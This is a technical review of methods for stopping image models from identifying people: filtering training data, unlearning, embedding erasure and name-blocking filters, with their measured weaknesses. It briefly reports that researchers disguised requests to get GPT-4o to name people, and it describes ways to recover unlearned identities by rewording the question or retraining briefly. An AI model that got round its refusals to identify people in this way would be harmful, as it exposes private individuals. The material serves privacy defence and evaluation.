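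## Keeping identities out of the training data

Because an audit can miss what a model has learned, a developer may prefer to keep information about individuals out of the training data. The developer can blur or cover faces, remove names from captions, or leave out pictures of people.

Blurring mainly targets face discrimination, because it hides the details that distinguish one face from another. It also makes naming harder, but a caption can still link a name to someone's hair, build or clothes. Removing names targets only naming, since a model can learn to match faces without captions. Leaving out pictures of people targets both abilities. But a road-scene segmenter has to learn what people look like, so its developer could leave these pictures out only when pre-training the encoder.

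### Blurred faces and missing names

Meta blurred faces and vehicle licence plates in SA-1B, the 11 million photographs it collected for SAM. Mintun and colleagues write that the blurring is "in the released images", which leaves open whether Meta trained SAM on the blurred copies or the originals.

SAM's low face-matching scores are weak evidence that blurring works. SAM also learned without captions, and averaging its embeddings may have hidden some of the information. To isolate the effect of blurring, someone would have to train a second SAM in the same way on unblurred photographs.

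Google researchers removed names from two widely used caption datasets. The older one, Conceptual Captions, replaced both "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart" with "actor", because names made it too hard for a model to learn to write captions. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) used software to detect people's names and replaced them with a placeholder to protect privacy. This changed about a quarter of the 12.4 million captions.

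A caption can still identify someone after a placeholder replaces their name. In one published example, the caption describes the person as the first US president to attend a tournament at a sumo arena in Tokyo. If many captions described him in similar ways, a model might learn to find him from a description, though not from his name.

The best evidence on removing names comes from the small CLIP models that Hintersdorf and colleagues trained on Conceptual Captions. The researchers left out the named photographs of a control group of celebrities. The test for naming rarely flagged this group, so the models had learned few, if any, of their names. (This is weaker evidence about removing names if most of the control group did not appear in the pictures at all.) But the test detected nearly all of the 100 celebrities who had 75 named photographs each, although these photographs made up only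 0.27% of the data (7,500 of 2.8 million pairs). A filter that misses a small share of the data can therefore fail completely for some people.

### How many faces a filter misses

If a developer blurs the faces in a dataset using a detector that finds 99% of them, and the dataset has a billion faces, ten million will remain unblurred. The risk to any one person depends on how many of those faces are theirs.

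The filter protects a private person much better than a film star. If the detector catches 99% of photographs, it has a 90% chance of catching all ten photographs of a person who has ten in the dataset (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Hong and colleagues searched a 0.1% sample of CommonPool, the public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and found about 113,000 samples that mentioned one of 45,829 celebrities. That suggests an average of about 2,500 samples per celebrity in the full collection. If Maria Lund has 2,500 captioned photographs, the detector misses about 25 of them. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, 25 to 50 photographs were enough to detect about three in five people.

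Actual detectors miss more than 1%. *DataComp* (2023) reports a test of CommonPool's detector on 3,293 pictures. In 90.5% of the pictures with clearly visible faces, the detector found all of those faces. The curators had shrunk the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels to save computation, so a face that took up a twentieth of the picture's width was only about 11 pixels wide.

Hong and colleagues checked the result by running a second detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found a face where the curators' detector had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and confirmed real human faces in 854. The others contained drawings or no face. Scaling up gives

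854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million

pictures, with a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 119 million. This is a lower bound, because both detectors may have missed the same face, and the count leaves out pictures in which the first detector found one face but missed another.

Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, so a model could learn little from them. But the researchers also found many clear faces. In 52 of the 854 pictures, the image or its caption included a name. At that rate, the full collection would have between six and seven million pictures with an unblurred face and a name, though some of the names may belong to other people.

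Users can also switch the blurring off. CommonPool consists of links and captions, and each user runs a program that downloads the pictures and, by default, blurs the faces. The collection lists the position of every detected face, which would help anyone who wanted to extract the faces.

### Names that appear inside pictures

Blurring faces and editing captions don't remove the text inside a picture. In *Privacy in Image Datasets* (February 2026), Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues reported searching LAION-400M for pregnancy ultrasounds. They found 833 different pictures, including baby shower invitations and photographs of couples holding a scan. Using software to read the text in these pictures, they found 677 personal details, including 228 names, 120 locations and 30 phone numbers. Nearly 23% of the pictures contained at least one personal detail.

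The true number of names is probably higher than the 228 the software reported. Two of the researchers checked 200 pictures by hand and found that 62% of the names reported by the software were correct, but that it had found only 35% of the real ones. If those rates hold for all 833 pictures, there are about 400 real names (228 × 0.62 / 0.35).

The software also recognised "Chole" as a name but missed "Jessica". This kind of error matters for any name filter because it can recur in every caption that contains the missed name. Suppose a developer blurs faces and removes names, and each filter misses a random 1% of Lund's 2,500 pictures. On average, only 0.25 pictures would get past both filters, so probably no picture would show her face together with her name. But if the name filter never recognises "Lund" as a name, all 25 pictures with an unblurred face will still have her name attached.

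The ultrasound study shows that identifying text remains in training data, but not that models learn to recognise people from it. An ultrasound rarely shows a face that anyone could recognise later. Models are more likely to learn identities from conference badges or television interview captions, which put a name next to a clearly visible face.

### What a blurred face still contains

The usual method, Gaussian blurring, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This spreads out the information in a face but may not destroy it. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (*Privacy Blur*, 2025) tried to reverse the blurring by searching for a sharp image that would produce the same blurred one. They assumed the attacker knew the exact blurring program and the blurred area, which is realistic when a dataset's publishers release their code.

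The Meta researchers thought it unethical to test this by identifying real people, so they used digits and licence plates. With the lighter of two blurs, a plate-reading program got 35% of the characters right before they reversed the blur and 88% afterwards. When they instead replaced the whole plate with its average colour, the program got 22% right both before and after the attempted reversal, which was about its baseline.

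Another of their experiments is closer to pre-training. They trained a classifier on blurred house numbers labelled with the correct answers, and it classified 84% of new blurred digits correctly. When each digit was replaced with a single average colour, it classified about 20% correctly. Captions can similarly give a model the correct names for blurred faces. But the classifier only had to distinguish ten digits, and a model that learned to tell blurred faces apart might not recognise a sharp one.

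Filling the box around a face with a single colour removes everything inside it but leaves the person's hair and clothes outside it. In the celebrity study, these may have helped models name people whose faces were pixelated. In *Unsafe2Safe*, Dinh and Jin (2026) try to remove such clues by redrawing parts of the picture. An image-text model looks for private details and writes a description without them, a language model suggests replacements, and an image generator makes the changes, which can include altering a person's whole body or the text on a badge.

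In tests of classification, captioning and answering questions about images, models trained on pictures in which an image generator had redrawn the people were about as accurate as models trained on the originals. Segmentation could be harder, because a redrawn coat or hairstyle may no longer fit the mask that an annotator drew around the old one. The generator may also have learned the faces of real people from its own training data.

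### A network that trained without faces

In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how much a network could learn about faces when pictures of them were left out of its training data. They used software and two human raters to remove every picture with a human or other primate face, including cartoons, from ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. They then dropped categories with too few pictures left and trained a standard network to classify objects in the remaining 662,619 pictures.

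The researchers then froze the network's convolutional layers and fitted a new classifier to their output, using 250 photographs of each of 133 people. On new photographs of the same people, the classifier did better than chance and was significantly more accurate than one fitted to an ordinary version of the network, which had been trained on pictures with faces. They suggest that features learned from other objects can be combined to represent faces.

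The experiment shows that someone with labelled photographs can build a face recogniser on top of an encoder that has never trained on a face. However, the new classifier had two layers and trained on more than 33,000 photographs, so it may have learned much of the recognition itself. A network with random parameters would have been a useful control. The experiment also does not show that the network's own embeddings would match two photographs of a stranger.

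### The cost in accuracy

Mahloujifar and colleagues also provide the most recent figures on how hiding faces affects model performance. They trained models on pictures with faces altered in different ways and tested them on standard benchmarks. The MetaCLIP model was trained on 2.1 billion image-text pairs. Higher scores are better in all four rows.

| Task | Faces unaltered | Gaussian blur | Average colour | Black box |
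|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 75.9 | 75.0 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures with MetaCLIP | 64.8 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| Segmenting objects in COCO | 35.2 | 34.5 | 34.6 | 34.4 |
| Matching pixels to points on the body | 63.5 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

The segmentation score fell by 0.6 to 0.8 points, or about 2%, a loss many developers could accept. The loss was larger for matching pixels to the body, where the face is part of what the model has to locate. The average colour lowered the segmentation score no more than the Gaussian blur did, even though it hides much more.

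Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On a test with traffic signs, MetaCLIP gained 3.5 points from blurring and lost 2.6 from black boxes, although faces should hardly matter for reading traffic signs. But other studies found small losses too. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) measured a slight but consistent drop in accuracy across several classifiers, and in one comparison in *DataComp*, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 28.7% to 28.2%.

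Blurring faces in training data can reduce performance more in models that generate images. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) describes doing this for a model that turns segmentation maps into images, using SAM to outline the faces. A score for how well the generated images followed the maps was lower than with unblurred data by 5.0 points on one dataset, 3.9 on another and 0.4 on a third. The unblurred results came from earlier publications, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

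The benefit of blurring is much less certain than its drawbacks. Mahloujifar and colleagues did not test whether their MetaCLIP models could still name people. An ordinary MetaCLIP model can name many celebrities, so a good way to find out would be to repeat the 2026 naming test by Rubab, Tong and Ross on versions trained with blurred or covered faces. The limited evidence from CommonPool is discouraging. Hong and colleagues report that models trained on its blurred version could still classify people by race and gender much better than chance. The models may have used faces that the blurring missed, or clues outside the face.

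### Parts trained on other data

Filtering a segmentation dataset, even perfectly, affects only what a model learns from that dataset. SAM's image encoder was pre-trained before Meta trained it to draw masks, so blurring faces in SA-1B could not prevent the encoder from learning about faces during pre-training.

Meta's experimental version of SAM with text prompts shows how names could enter a segmentation system through another component. SA-1B has no captions, so Mintun and colleagues used CLIP to produce an image embedding for each large enough mask that human annotators had helped to make, and trained SAM to accept this embedding as a prompt. CLIP places matching images and texts close together, so when a user later typed some text, the system could use CLIP's embedding of that text instead. If CLIP places Lund's name near pictures of her, SAM could receive a prompt that points to her,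 although no name ever appeared in SAM's own training data. The researchers did not test this with people's names.

Whether LangSAM links names to people depends more on the captions used to train Grounding DINO than on anything in SA-1B. For SAM 3, the captions used to pre-train its encoders matter too. A developer who downloads such components usually cannot filter their training data, but can choose components that were trained on suitable data. An encoder trained without text, such as DINOv2, had no captions from which to learn names, though it can still match some faces.

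### Is there anything left to recover?

Supporters of filtering argue that it is the only method that leaves nothing to recover. A developer can try to remove or hide what a model has learned, but an attacker may find a way to bring it back. Lohanimit and colleagues cite evidence that models do not fully forget a concept, and see auditing datasets as a way to address the cause directly. Hong and colleagues add that many developers train on the same collection, so cleaning it once may be more effective than correcting every model separately.

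The argument holds for naming as long as the filter catches nearly everything. A model cannot learn that a certain face belongs to Maria Lund if nothing in its training data connects the two. The low error rate for the control group in Hintersdorf and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. But a filter that misses 1% of the data may leave enough photographs of a celebrity for the model to learn from, and the filters researchers have tested miss more. Filtering therefore best protects people with few captioned photographs, and for celebrities the developer also has to test the trained model.

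The argument for filtering is much weaker for face discrimination. The network of Xu and colleagues had no faces in its training data, yet a new classifier could use its features to tell 133 people apart. Filtering may make an encoder worse at separating faces without extra training, but it cannot stop someone from using labelled photographs to add that ability.

Filtering also comes too late for existing models. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets about 2.2 million times by the time of Hong and colleagues' audit. CommonPool's curators could improve the face detector and publish a new version, but this would not change the copies people already have or the models trained on them.

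## Removing the knowledge from a trained model, or blocking its use

A developer whose model already recognises Maria Lund could train it again without her pictures, but this is expensive. *SALMUBench* (Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez, 2026) reports that training CLIP models from scratch took about 65 hours on 128 graphics processors. Few companies could repeat that for every person who asks to be forgotten. Unlearning, a cheaper option, changes the trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Blocking leaves the knowledge in the model but is meant to stop users from reaching it.

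### Why forgetting one person affects others

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses:

L = L_keep + λ L_forget

L_forget is small when the model no longer connects Lund's pictures with her name, and L_keep is small when its behavior on everything else is unchanged. The number λ sets their relative weight.

A very simple model shows why the two losses conflict. Suppose the image encoder ends in a matrix W. Let x_L be the features of Lund's picture and t_L the embedding of her name, both of length 1. The score for the pair is t_L · W x_L, and the most direct way to lower it is to take a step against its gradient:

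new W = W − η t_L x_Lᵀ

Lund's score falls by η. The score of another film star, Nina Falk, falls by

η × (t_F · t_L) × (x_F · x_L)

If the two names have a similarity of 0.6 and the pictures' features a similarity of 0.8, Falk loses 0.48 for every 1 that Lund loses. For a picture of a bus, where both similarities are 0.1, the loss is 0.01, so the damage is mainly to people who resemble Lund.

The developer can repair Falk's score by raising it 0.48η, but that step also raises Lund's score by 0.48 × 0.48η, or about 0.23η. Lund's score has then fallen by only 0.77η, so the developer needs steps about 30% larger to reach the original goal. If the overlap were 0.95 instead of 0.48, the steps would have to be about ten times larger, because 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10. Larger changes to W are more likely to damage something that nobody tested.

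### Mapping a person to a neutral embedding

*Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) uses backdoors, an attack technique, to protect privacy. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, such as a pattern in the corner of an image. Here the trigger is a person's name or face, and the model responds by producing a neutral embedding.

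The method starts with two copies of a CLIP encoder. One copy, M, stays frozen, and training changes the other, M′, to minimise

L = −average cos(M(x), M′(x)) − α × average cos(Δ, M′(z)) + β × |θ′ − θ|

The first average covers ordinary inputs x, for which the two copies should agree. The second covers inputs z that contain the person, and the embeddings of these inputs should move to the neutral target Δ. The last term penalises changes to the parameters.

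For names, the researchers replaced a random word in an ordinary caption with the name, turning "A boat on a lake" into "A boat Joe Biden a lake". The target was the embedding of the same caption with "human" in place of the name. For faces, they pasted photographs of the person onto unrelated pictures and used the average embedding of many celebrities' faces as the target. About 30 photographs of a person were enough, and the fine-tuning took a few minutes.

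The test used celebrities whom the Identity Inference Attack had detected before unlearning. After up to 64 of their names were removed from the text encoder, the attack detected none of them, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 0.7 percentage points. Because other embeddings hardly change, a developer can put the edited encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest.

Faces were harder to remove than names. When the researchers edited only the image encoder, the attack failed completely after they removed one or two people, but it succeeded more often as they removed more. Removing 64 faces also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.7 points, even with the penalty on parameter changes. A person's face looks different depending on the angle, the light and their age, while the spelling of their name stays the same. CLIP's face embeddings also lie closer together than its name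 embeddings, which makes it harder to move one person's embedding without moving others. Editing both encoders stopped the attack for every number of people tested.

Removing names works less well than a detection rate of zero suggests. The attack tests a person's usual name, which the researchers had trained the text encoder to treat as "human". Hintersdorf and colleagues suspect that a nickname or a famous role, such as "Terminator" for Arnold Schwarzenegger, could still work, but they did not test this. Removing only names also leaves the image encoder unchanged, so anyone with the original text encoder, which is public for many CLIP models, can pair the two and name people as before.

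### Changing a single layer

In *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2024), the researchers tried to limit side effects by changing only one layer of CLIP. Their method, SLUG, needs 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures of the person and a few thousand other captioned pictures. It computes the gradients of the two losses once and gives each layer two scores:

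importance = |gradient of L_forget| / |parameters of the layer|

alignment = cos(gradient of L_forget, gradient of L_keep)

The best layer to edit has high importance and low alignment, so changing it strongly affects recognition of the person but has little effect on anything else. In the example of Lund and Falk, low alignment corresponds to a small overlap. SLUG then moves the chosen layer along the gradient and searches for the step size that best balances forgetting the person with keeping the model's other knowledge.

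The table shows how often CLIP chose the right name or category. It compares SLUG with gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the model worse on the person's pictures.

| Model | Person to forget | Test with 100 celebrities | ImageNet objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Gradient ascent, larger steps | 0.0% | 24.9% | 35.9% |
| Gradient ascent, smaller steps | 0.0% | 53.9% | 60.0% |
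| SLUG | 0.0% | 58.3% | 60.0% |

With smaller steps, gradient ascent barely reduced accuracy on objects but lowered it by 7.5 points on celebrities. Shared features should produce this pattern, and a developer who tested only objects would have missed it. The choice of layer matters too. In a related test, changing a random layer also reduced accuracy on the forgotten people to zero, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy to 33.4%.

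Cai and colleagues also applied SLUG to the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5. Across ten celebrities, the share of pictures in which the model correctly named the person fell from 99.5% to an average of 2.8%. They asked only one question, "What is the name of the person in the image?", and they do not claim the model has completely lost the information.

### Forgetting without the original training data

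For SLUG, pictures of each person could be found in LAION-400M, but many developers do not have their model's pre-training data. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation. The method aims to make CLIP forget one kind of thing within a category, such as marmosets among monkeys, while still recognising the others. Forgetting Lund among people is a similar problem, although the method was not tested on people.

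Their method has three stages:

1. Forgetting. The program compares how sensitive each layer is to marmosets and to other monkeys, and selects layers that matter more for marmosets. It trains small added matrices in those layers to lower the similarity between marmoset pictures and the label "monkey".
2. Reminding. It trains the model on the other monkeys, because the first stage usually damages them too. It slightly alters these pictures so that their average features match statistics stored in the model, which reflect the original training data.
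3. Restoring. It mixes the new parameters with the original ones, new θ = αθ_forget + (1 − α)θ_original, and chooses the α that gives the best accuracy on a small set of test pictures.

The method preserved CLIP's accuracy on similar subgroups and other categories better than earlier methods did. The last stage needs particular care when the knowledge being removed is about a person, since mixing in the original parameters could also restore some of the knowledge about Lund. The second stage relies on batch normalisation layers, which store averages from training. Some CLIP models have these layers, but the transformer encoders in SAM and SAM 3 do not, so a developer would need another way to match the original data.

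### Rewording the question and retraining briefly

A model may stop answering one question while keeping the knowledge needed to answer it. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 unlearning methods for this problem. They used a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL that could already name ten public figures, and tried to make it forget three of them: Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne.

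The table shows how often the models named people in test pictures. The last two columns show the results after the researchers retrained each unlearned model on some of the pictures of the three forgotten people.

| Method | Seven people to keep | Three people to forget | After retraining on 1% of pictures | After retraining on 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.1% | 77.3% | – | – |
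| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| SLUG | 21.3% | 4.3% | 87.0% | 97.0% |
| MMUnlearner | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 45.3% |
| HFRU | 99.1% | 0.3% | 15.7% | 96.7% |

One percent was only about a dozen pictures, yet it was enough to undo SLUG. The model might have learned the three people afresh, but its accuracy on the seven other people also rose, from 21.3% to 82.0%. None of them appeared in the retraining pictures, so the model must still have had the knowledge needed to name them. SLUG had mostly interfered with the ability to give names. (Lin and colleagues simplified some details to compare the methods fairly, so SLUG might do better with more careful tuning.)

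HFRU, which some of the same researchers developed, had the best overall scores before retraining. It first trains the vision encoder on wrongly labelled pictures of the people to be forgotten, then rewards answers that describe a person without using the forgotten name. It also raised accuracy on the seven people the model was meant to keep recognising from 81.1% to 99.1%. A developer who wants a model to recognise fewer people should check whether it has become better at recognising those who weren't removed.

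After some removal methods, rewording the question made the model name people more often. After SLUG, the model named the three people in 4.3% of pictures when asked "What's the name of the person in this image?", but in 25.3% when told "Please identify the person in the image". With a hint, such as that the man was a veteran football coach, the rate was 32.7%. The model could have guessed some of these names from the hint. The seven people it was meant to still recognize included another football coach, Arsène Wenger, so counting how often the model called him Ferguson would have been a useful control.

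Lin and colleagues also asked the model directly whether each picture showed the person it really showed, such as Ferguson. After SLUG, the model answered yes for 88.7% of the forgotten people's pictures. But every question contained the right name, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Low rates are more informative. HFRU reduced the yes answers to 4.0% for forgotten people while keeping 99.4% for the others, which a general tendency to answer yes or no cannot explain.

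Retraining on unrelated pictures did not bring the names back, but it made the models worse at naming the seven people they were supposed to keep. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore be less risky than retraining on pictures of the forgotten person, although the researchers tried only one unrelated dataset.

A stronger retraining test would also retrain a model that was never trained on data about the person. If that model learns the name as fast as the unlearned model does, the unlearned model probably retained little knowledge of the person. Selvas-Sala and colleagues have released a suitable pair of CLIP models. Both were trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs, but one was also trained on 60,000 pairs that linked 774 invented people to details such as phone numbers and jobs.

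They also kept some of the invented people, and some facts about the others, out of the data given to the unlearning methods. A good method should leave this knowledge intact. The tested methods either failed to erase the targeted knowledge effectively or erased more than they should have.

### Finding the person by another route

In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to reach a model's knowledge of a person that a direct question misses. They taught several models about 60 invented people, each with photographs, fingerprints, documents and relationships, and then tried to remove the knowledge of five of them. The table shows the share of questions that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered correctly.

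| Model | Facts about forgotten people | Who a fact or picture belongs to | Two items linked to one person | Relationships | Facts about kept people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about anyone | 8.1% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 7.7% |
| After learning | 98.6% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 71.1% | 100.0% |
| MMUnlearner, language part | 14.3% | 20.0% | 77.5% | 33.3% | 64.0% |
| R2MU | 8.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 8.2% |

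R2MU returned the model almost to its starting state, even for the 55 people whose information was supposed to be retained. MMUnlearner was more selective but still removed a third of the facts about those people.

Sun and colleagues argue that knowledge of relationships survives when knowledge of facts does not. They compare the model's scores after MMUnlearner was applied, which were 33.3% on relationships and 14.3% on facts. But the model scored 28.9% on relationships before it was trained on the individuals, so little of that knowledge seems to have survived in this case. The argument is stronger for the 4-billion-parameter model, where MMUnlearner cut correct answers about facts from 98.6% to 44.8%, while correct answers about relationships rose slightly, from 71.1% to 75.6%.

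Reversing the question also exposed hidden knowledge. The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter model on facts it had known in both directions. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, it could give the fact for a person in only 4% of cases, but could still name the person from the fact in 60%. The equivalent test for a segmentation system would be typing "the star of" followed by a film title instead of "Maria Lund".

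The score for linking two items rose from 65.0% to 77.5% for the forgotten people, which could mean that unlearning made them easier to track. But every pair in this test belonged to one person, so a model could also raise its score by answering yes more often. That would explain the results for the smallest model, where the score rose for both forgotten and kept people, but not for the 8-billion-parameter model, where the score for kept people fell from 52.3% to 30.2%. However, the percentages imply that the test had only 40 pairs for the forgotten people, so the rise amounts to five pairs.

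### Resetting neurons

Jankowski and colleagues suggested resetting the neurons that hold most of the celebrity knowledge but did not test this. Sun and colleagues tested a similar method, MANU, which removes neurons that matter more for the people a model should forget than for those it should remember. All three sizes of Qwen3-VL correctly answered 98.6% of factual questions about the people they were meant to forget, both before and after MANU was applied. Sun and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is spread across many neurons. MANU may also have removed too few neurons. In addition, the models had learned about these people in a short fine-tuning, which could store knowledge differently from pre-training.

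The result still fits OpenAI's finding that, in CLIP, most people have no neuron of their own to reset. Donald Trump has one, but resetting it would also affect the model's response to campaign hats.

The other unlearning techniques that Jankowski and colleagues mention are more promising, at least against users who can only type prompts. The methods for CLIP would need adapting, because Grounding DINO, the part of LangSAM that handles names, has no single whole-image embedding that the developer could move to a neutral target.

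### Erasing a direction from the embeddings

Unlearning changes a model's parameters, but a developer can also change the embeddings it produces. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, makes it impossible for a linear probe to separate chosen groups, while moving the embeddings as little as possible on average. A linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if all the groups have the same average embedding, so LEACE makes the averages equal. For two groups whose averages differ by d, it replaces each embedding x with

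new x = x − d × [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

Here μ is the average of all the embeddings, and the matrix Σ describes how their numbers vary together.

Suppose two pictures of Lund have the embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 2), and two pictures of other people have (1, 0) and (3, 0). The overall average is (2, 1), and the group averages differ by d = (0, 2). Σ is the identity matrix here, so it has no effect. For Lund's second picture, x − μ = (1, 1), so the fraction is 2/4 and LEACE subtracts (0, 1), which gives (3, 1). The four embeddings become (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 1), so they no longer show which pictures are of Lund.

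However, the second number may also have helped the mask decoder with something else, for example finding the edge of long hair, in which case the decoder has lost that information for everyone. The problem grows with the number of people, because making k people inseparable can remove up to k − 1 directions, and each of SAM's embeddings has only 256 numbers. Doing this for 257 people could therefore replace every embedding with the same average, leaving SAM unable to segment anything.

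LEACE can also miss non-linear information. Suppose Lund's pictures are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the others are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. No linear probe can separate them, but multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for Lund and −1 for everyone else. SAM's mask decoder is not linear and could in principle use such a pattern. A developer who erases a direction should test the result with a non-linear probe and compare the masks before and after.

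### Forgetting a name does not stop face matching

If a developer removes a name from the text encoder only, the image encoder can still tell faces apart exactly as well as before. Mapping a face to a neutral embedding does not solve this either. If it worked perfectly, every photograph of Lund would get the same embedding, so any two would have a similarity of 1. Nobody could name her from the embedding, but her photographs would be easier to match with each other.

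Deleting a person's data and retraining the model would not help much, because face recognition models can recognise people who were not in their training data. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 100,000 people and tested it on 1,000 others. It matched 91.2% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%. The researchers had to use photographs of these 1,000 people to train the model not to recognise them.

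Their best method gives each photograph of a person its own target direction, nearly at right angles to all the other targets. The loss is

L_forget = average (1 − f(x_i) · U_i)

where f(x_i) is the embedding of photograph i and U_i is its target. The table compares this method with an older one that pushes each photograph away from the most similar other photograph of the same person. The first three rows show matches at a false match rate of 0.01%. The last shows how often the model found the right person in a large gallery when it wrongly identified only 0.01% of people who were not there.

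| Test | Original model | Pushing photographs apart | Separate target for each photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people, photographs used in unlearning | 91.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Forgotten people, new photographs | 91.2% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| Kept people, matching | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Kept people, search | 90.2% | 93.3% | 69.4% |

Forgetting worked less well on new photographs than on those used for unlearning, so an audit that reused the unlearning photographs would overstate how much the model had forgotten. With separate targets, loosening the false match rate to 1% raised the match rate for new photographs to 38.0%, compared with 0.2% for those used in unlearning. The method also made it much harder to find people the model was not supposed to forget.

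Someone who already knew that several photographs showed the same person could recover more. Öztürk and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a forgotten person's photographs and compared the average with a new photograph. At a false match rate of 0.1%, this raised the share of matches from 1% to 27%. They conclude that an operator must also delete the averaged embeddings in old databases. Each method also changes other people's scores in a characteristic way, which could reveal that someone has altered the model.

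These were specialised face recognition models. SAM matches faces so poorly that there may be little face discrimination to remove. A segmenter built on a CLIP encoder has much more, but training against a person's face alone could leave the model able to recognise them from hair, clothes and background.

### Blocking names instead

The simplest block is a filter that checks each prompt for personal names before the model receives it. The filter takes almost no compute and does not affect the masks for other prompts.

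A filter may miss misspellings, nicknames and film roles, and one that blocks "Rose" will also stop a gardener from segmenting roses. It does nothing if the system accepts a photograph of the person as a prompt. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that the list of blocked names is itself private information, which is a problem if the filter ships with the model. Scrambling the list would help only a little, because anyone could run a million common names through the same process and look for matches.

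Developers can also train an assistant to refuse to identify people, though Webster and Furon got names from GPT-4o by disguising the request. An assistant that refuses to say who is in a picture may still segment a person it is asked for by name. In a system like SAM 3 Agent, the language model could mark Maria Lund by choosing mask number 2 without writing her name, so the developer should test requests to mark a person separately from requests to name one.

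A detector with a fixed vocabulary is a much stronger block. A road-scene segmenter may need only "person", "car", "road" and a few dozen other categories. If the developer trains it to output only those categories, users cannot enter a name as a prompt. The encoder may still contain information about faces, but an ordinary user of the segmenter cannot ask for it. But the system loses the flexibility of text prompts, which is the main reason to use LangSAM or SAM 3.

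All these blocks depend on the developer controlling the software. A company that runs a model on its own servers can return only masks, keep its filter private and limit repeated attempts. Once people can download the model's parameters, they can delete the filter, read the internal scores or connect the encoder to another text encoder. Unlearning offers more protection here because it changes the parameters, but a short retraining may reverse it. If the developer published the original model before unlearning, users can keep the older copy.

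### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law applies to personal data, so it matters whether a trained model still contains any. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and asked regulators to decide case by case.

A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain this data. They can look at how the developer selected the training data, trained the model and tested it against known attacks.

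A name filter alone is unlikely to meet this standard for a downloadable model, because removing it is an obvious thing for a user to try. A developer who uses unlearning has a better case, but should expect to be asked whether the model can still identify the person in new photographs, from other descriptions or after brief retraining. The two conditions concern people whose data helped to train the model, so an encoder could meet both and still match two photographs of someone who was not in the training data. Anyone who used it to identify that person would still have to comply with data protection law for the photographs themselves.
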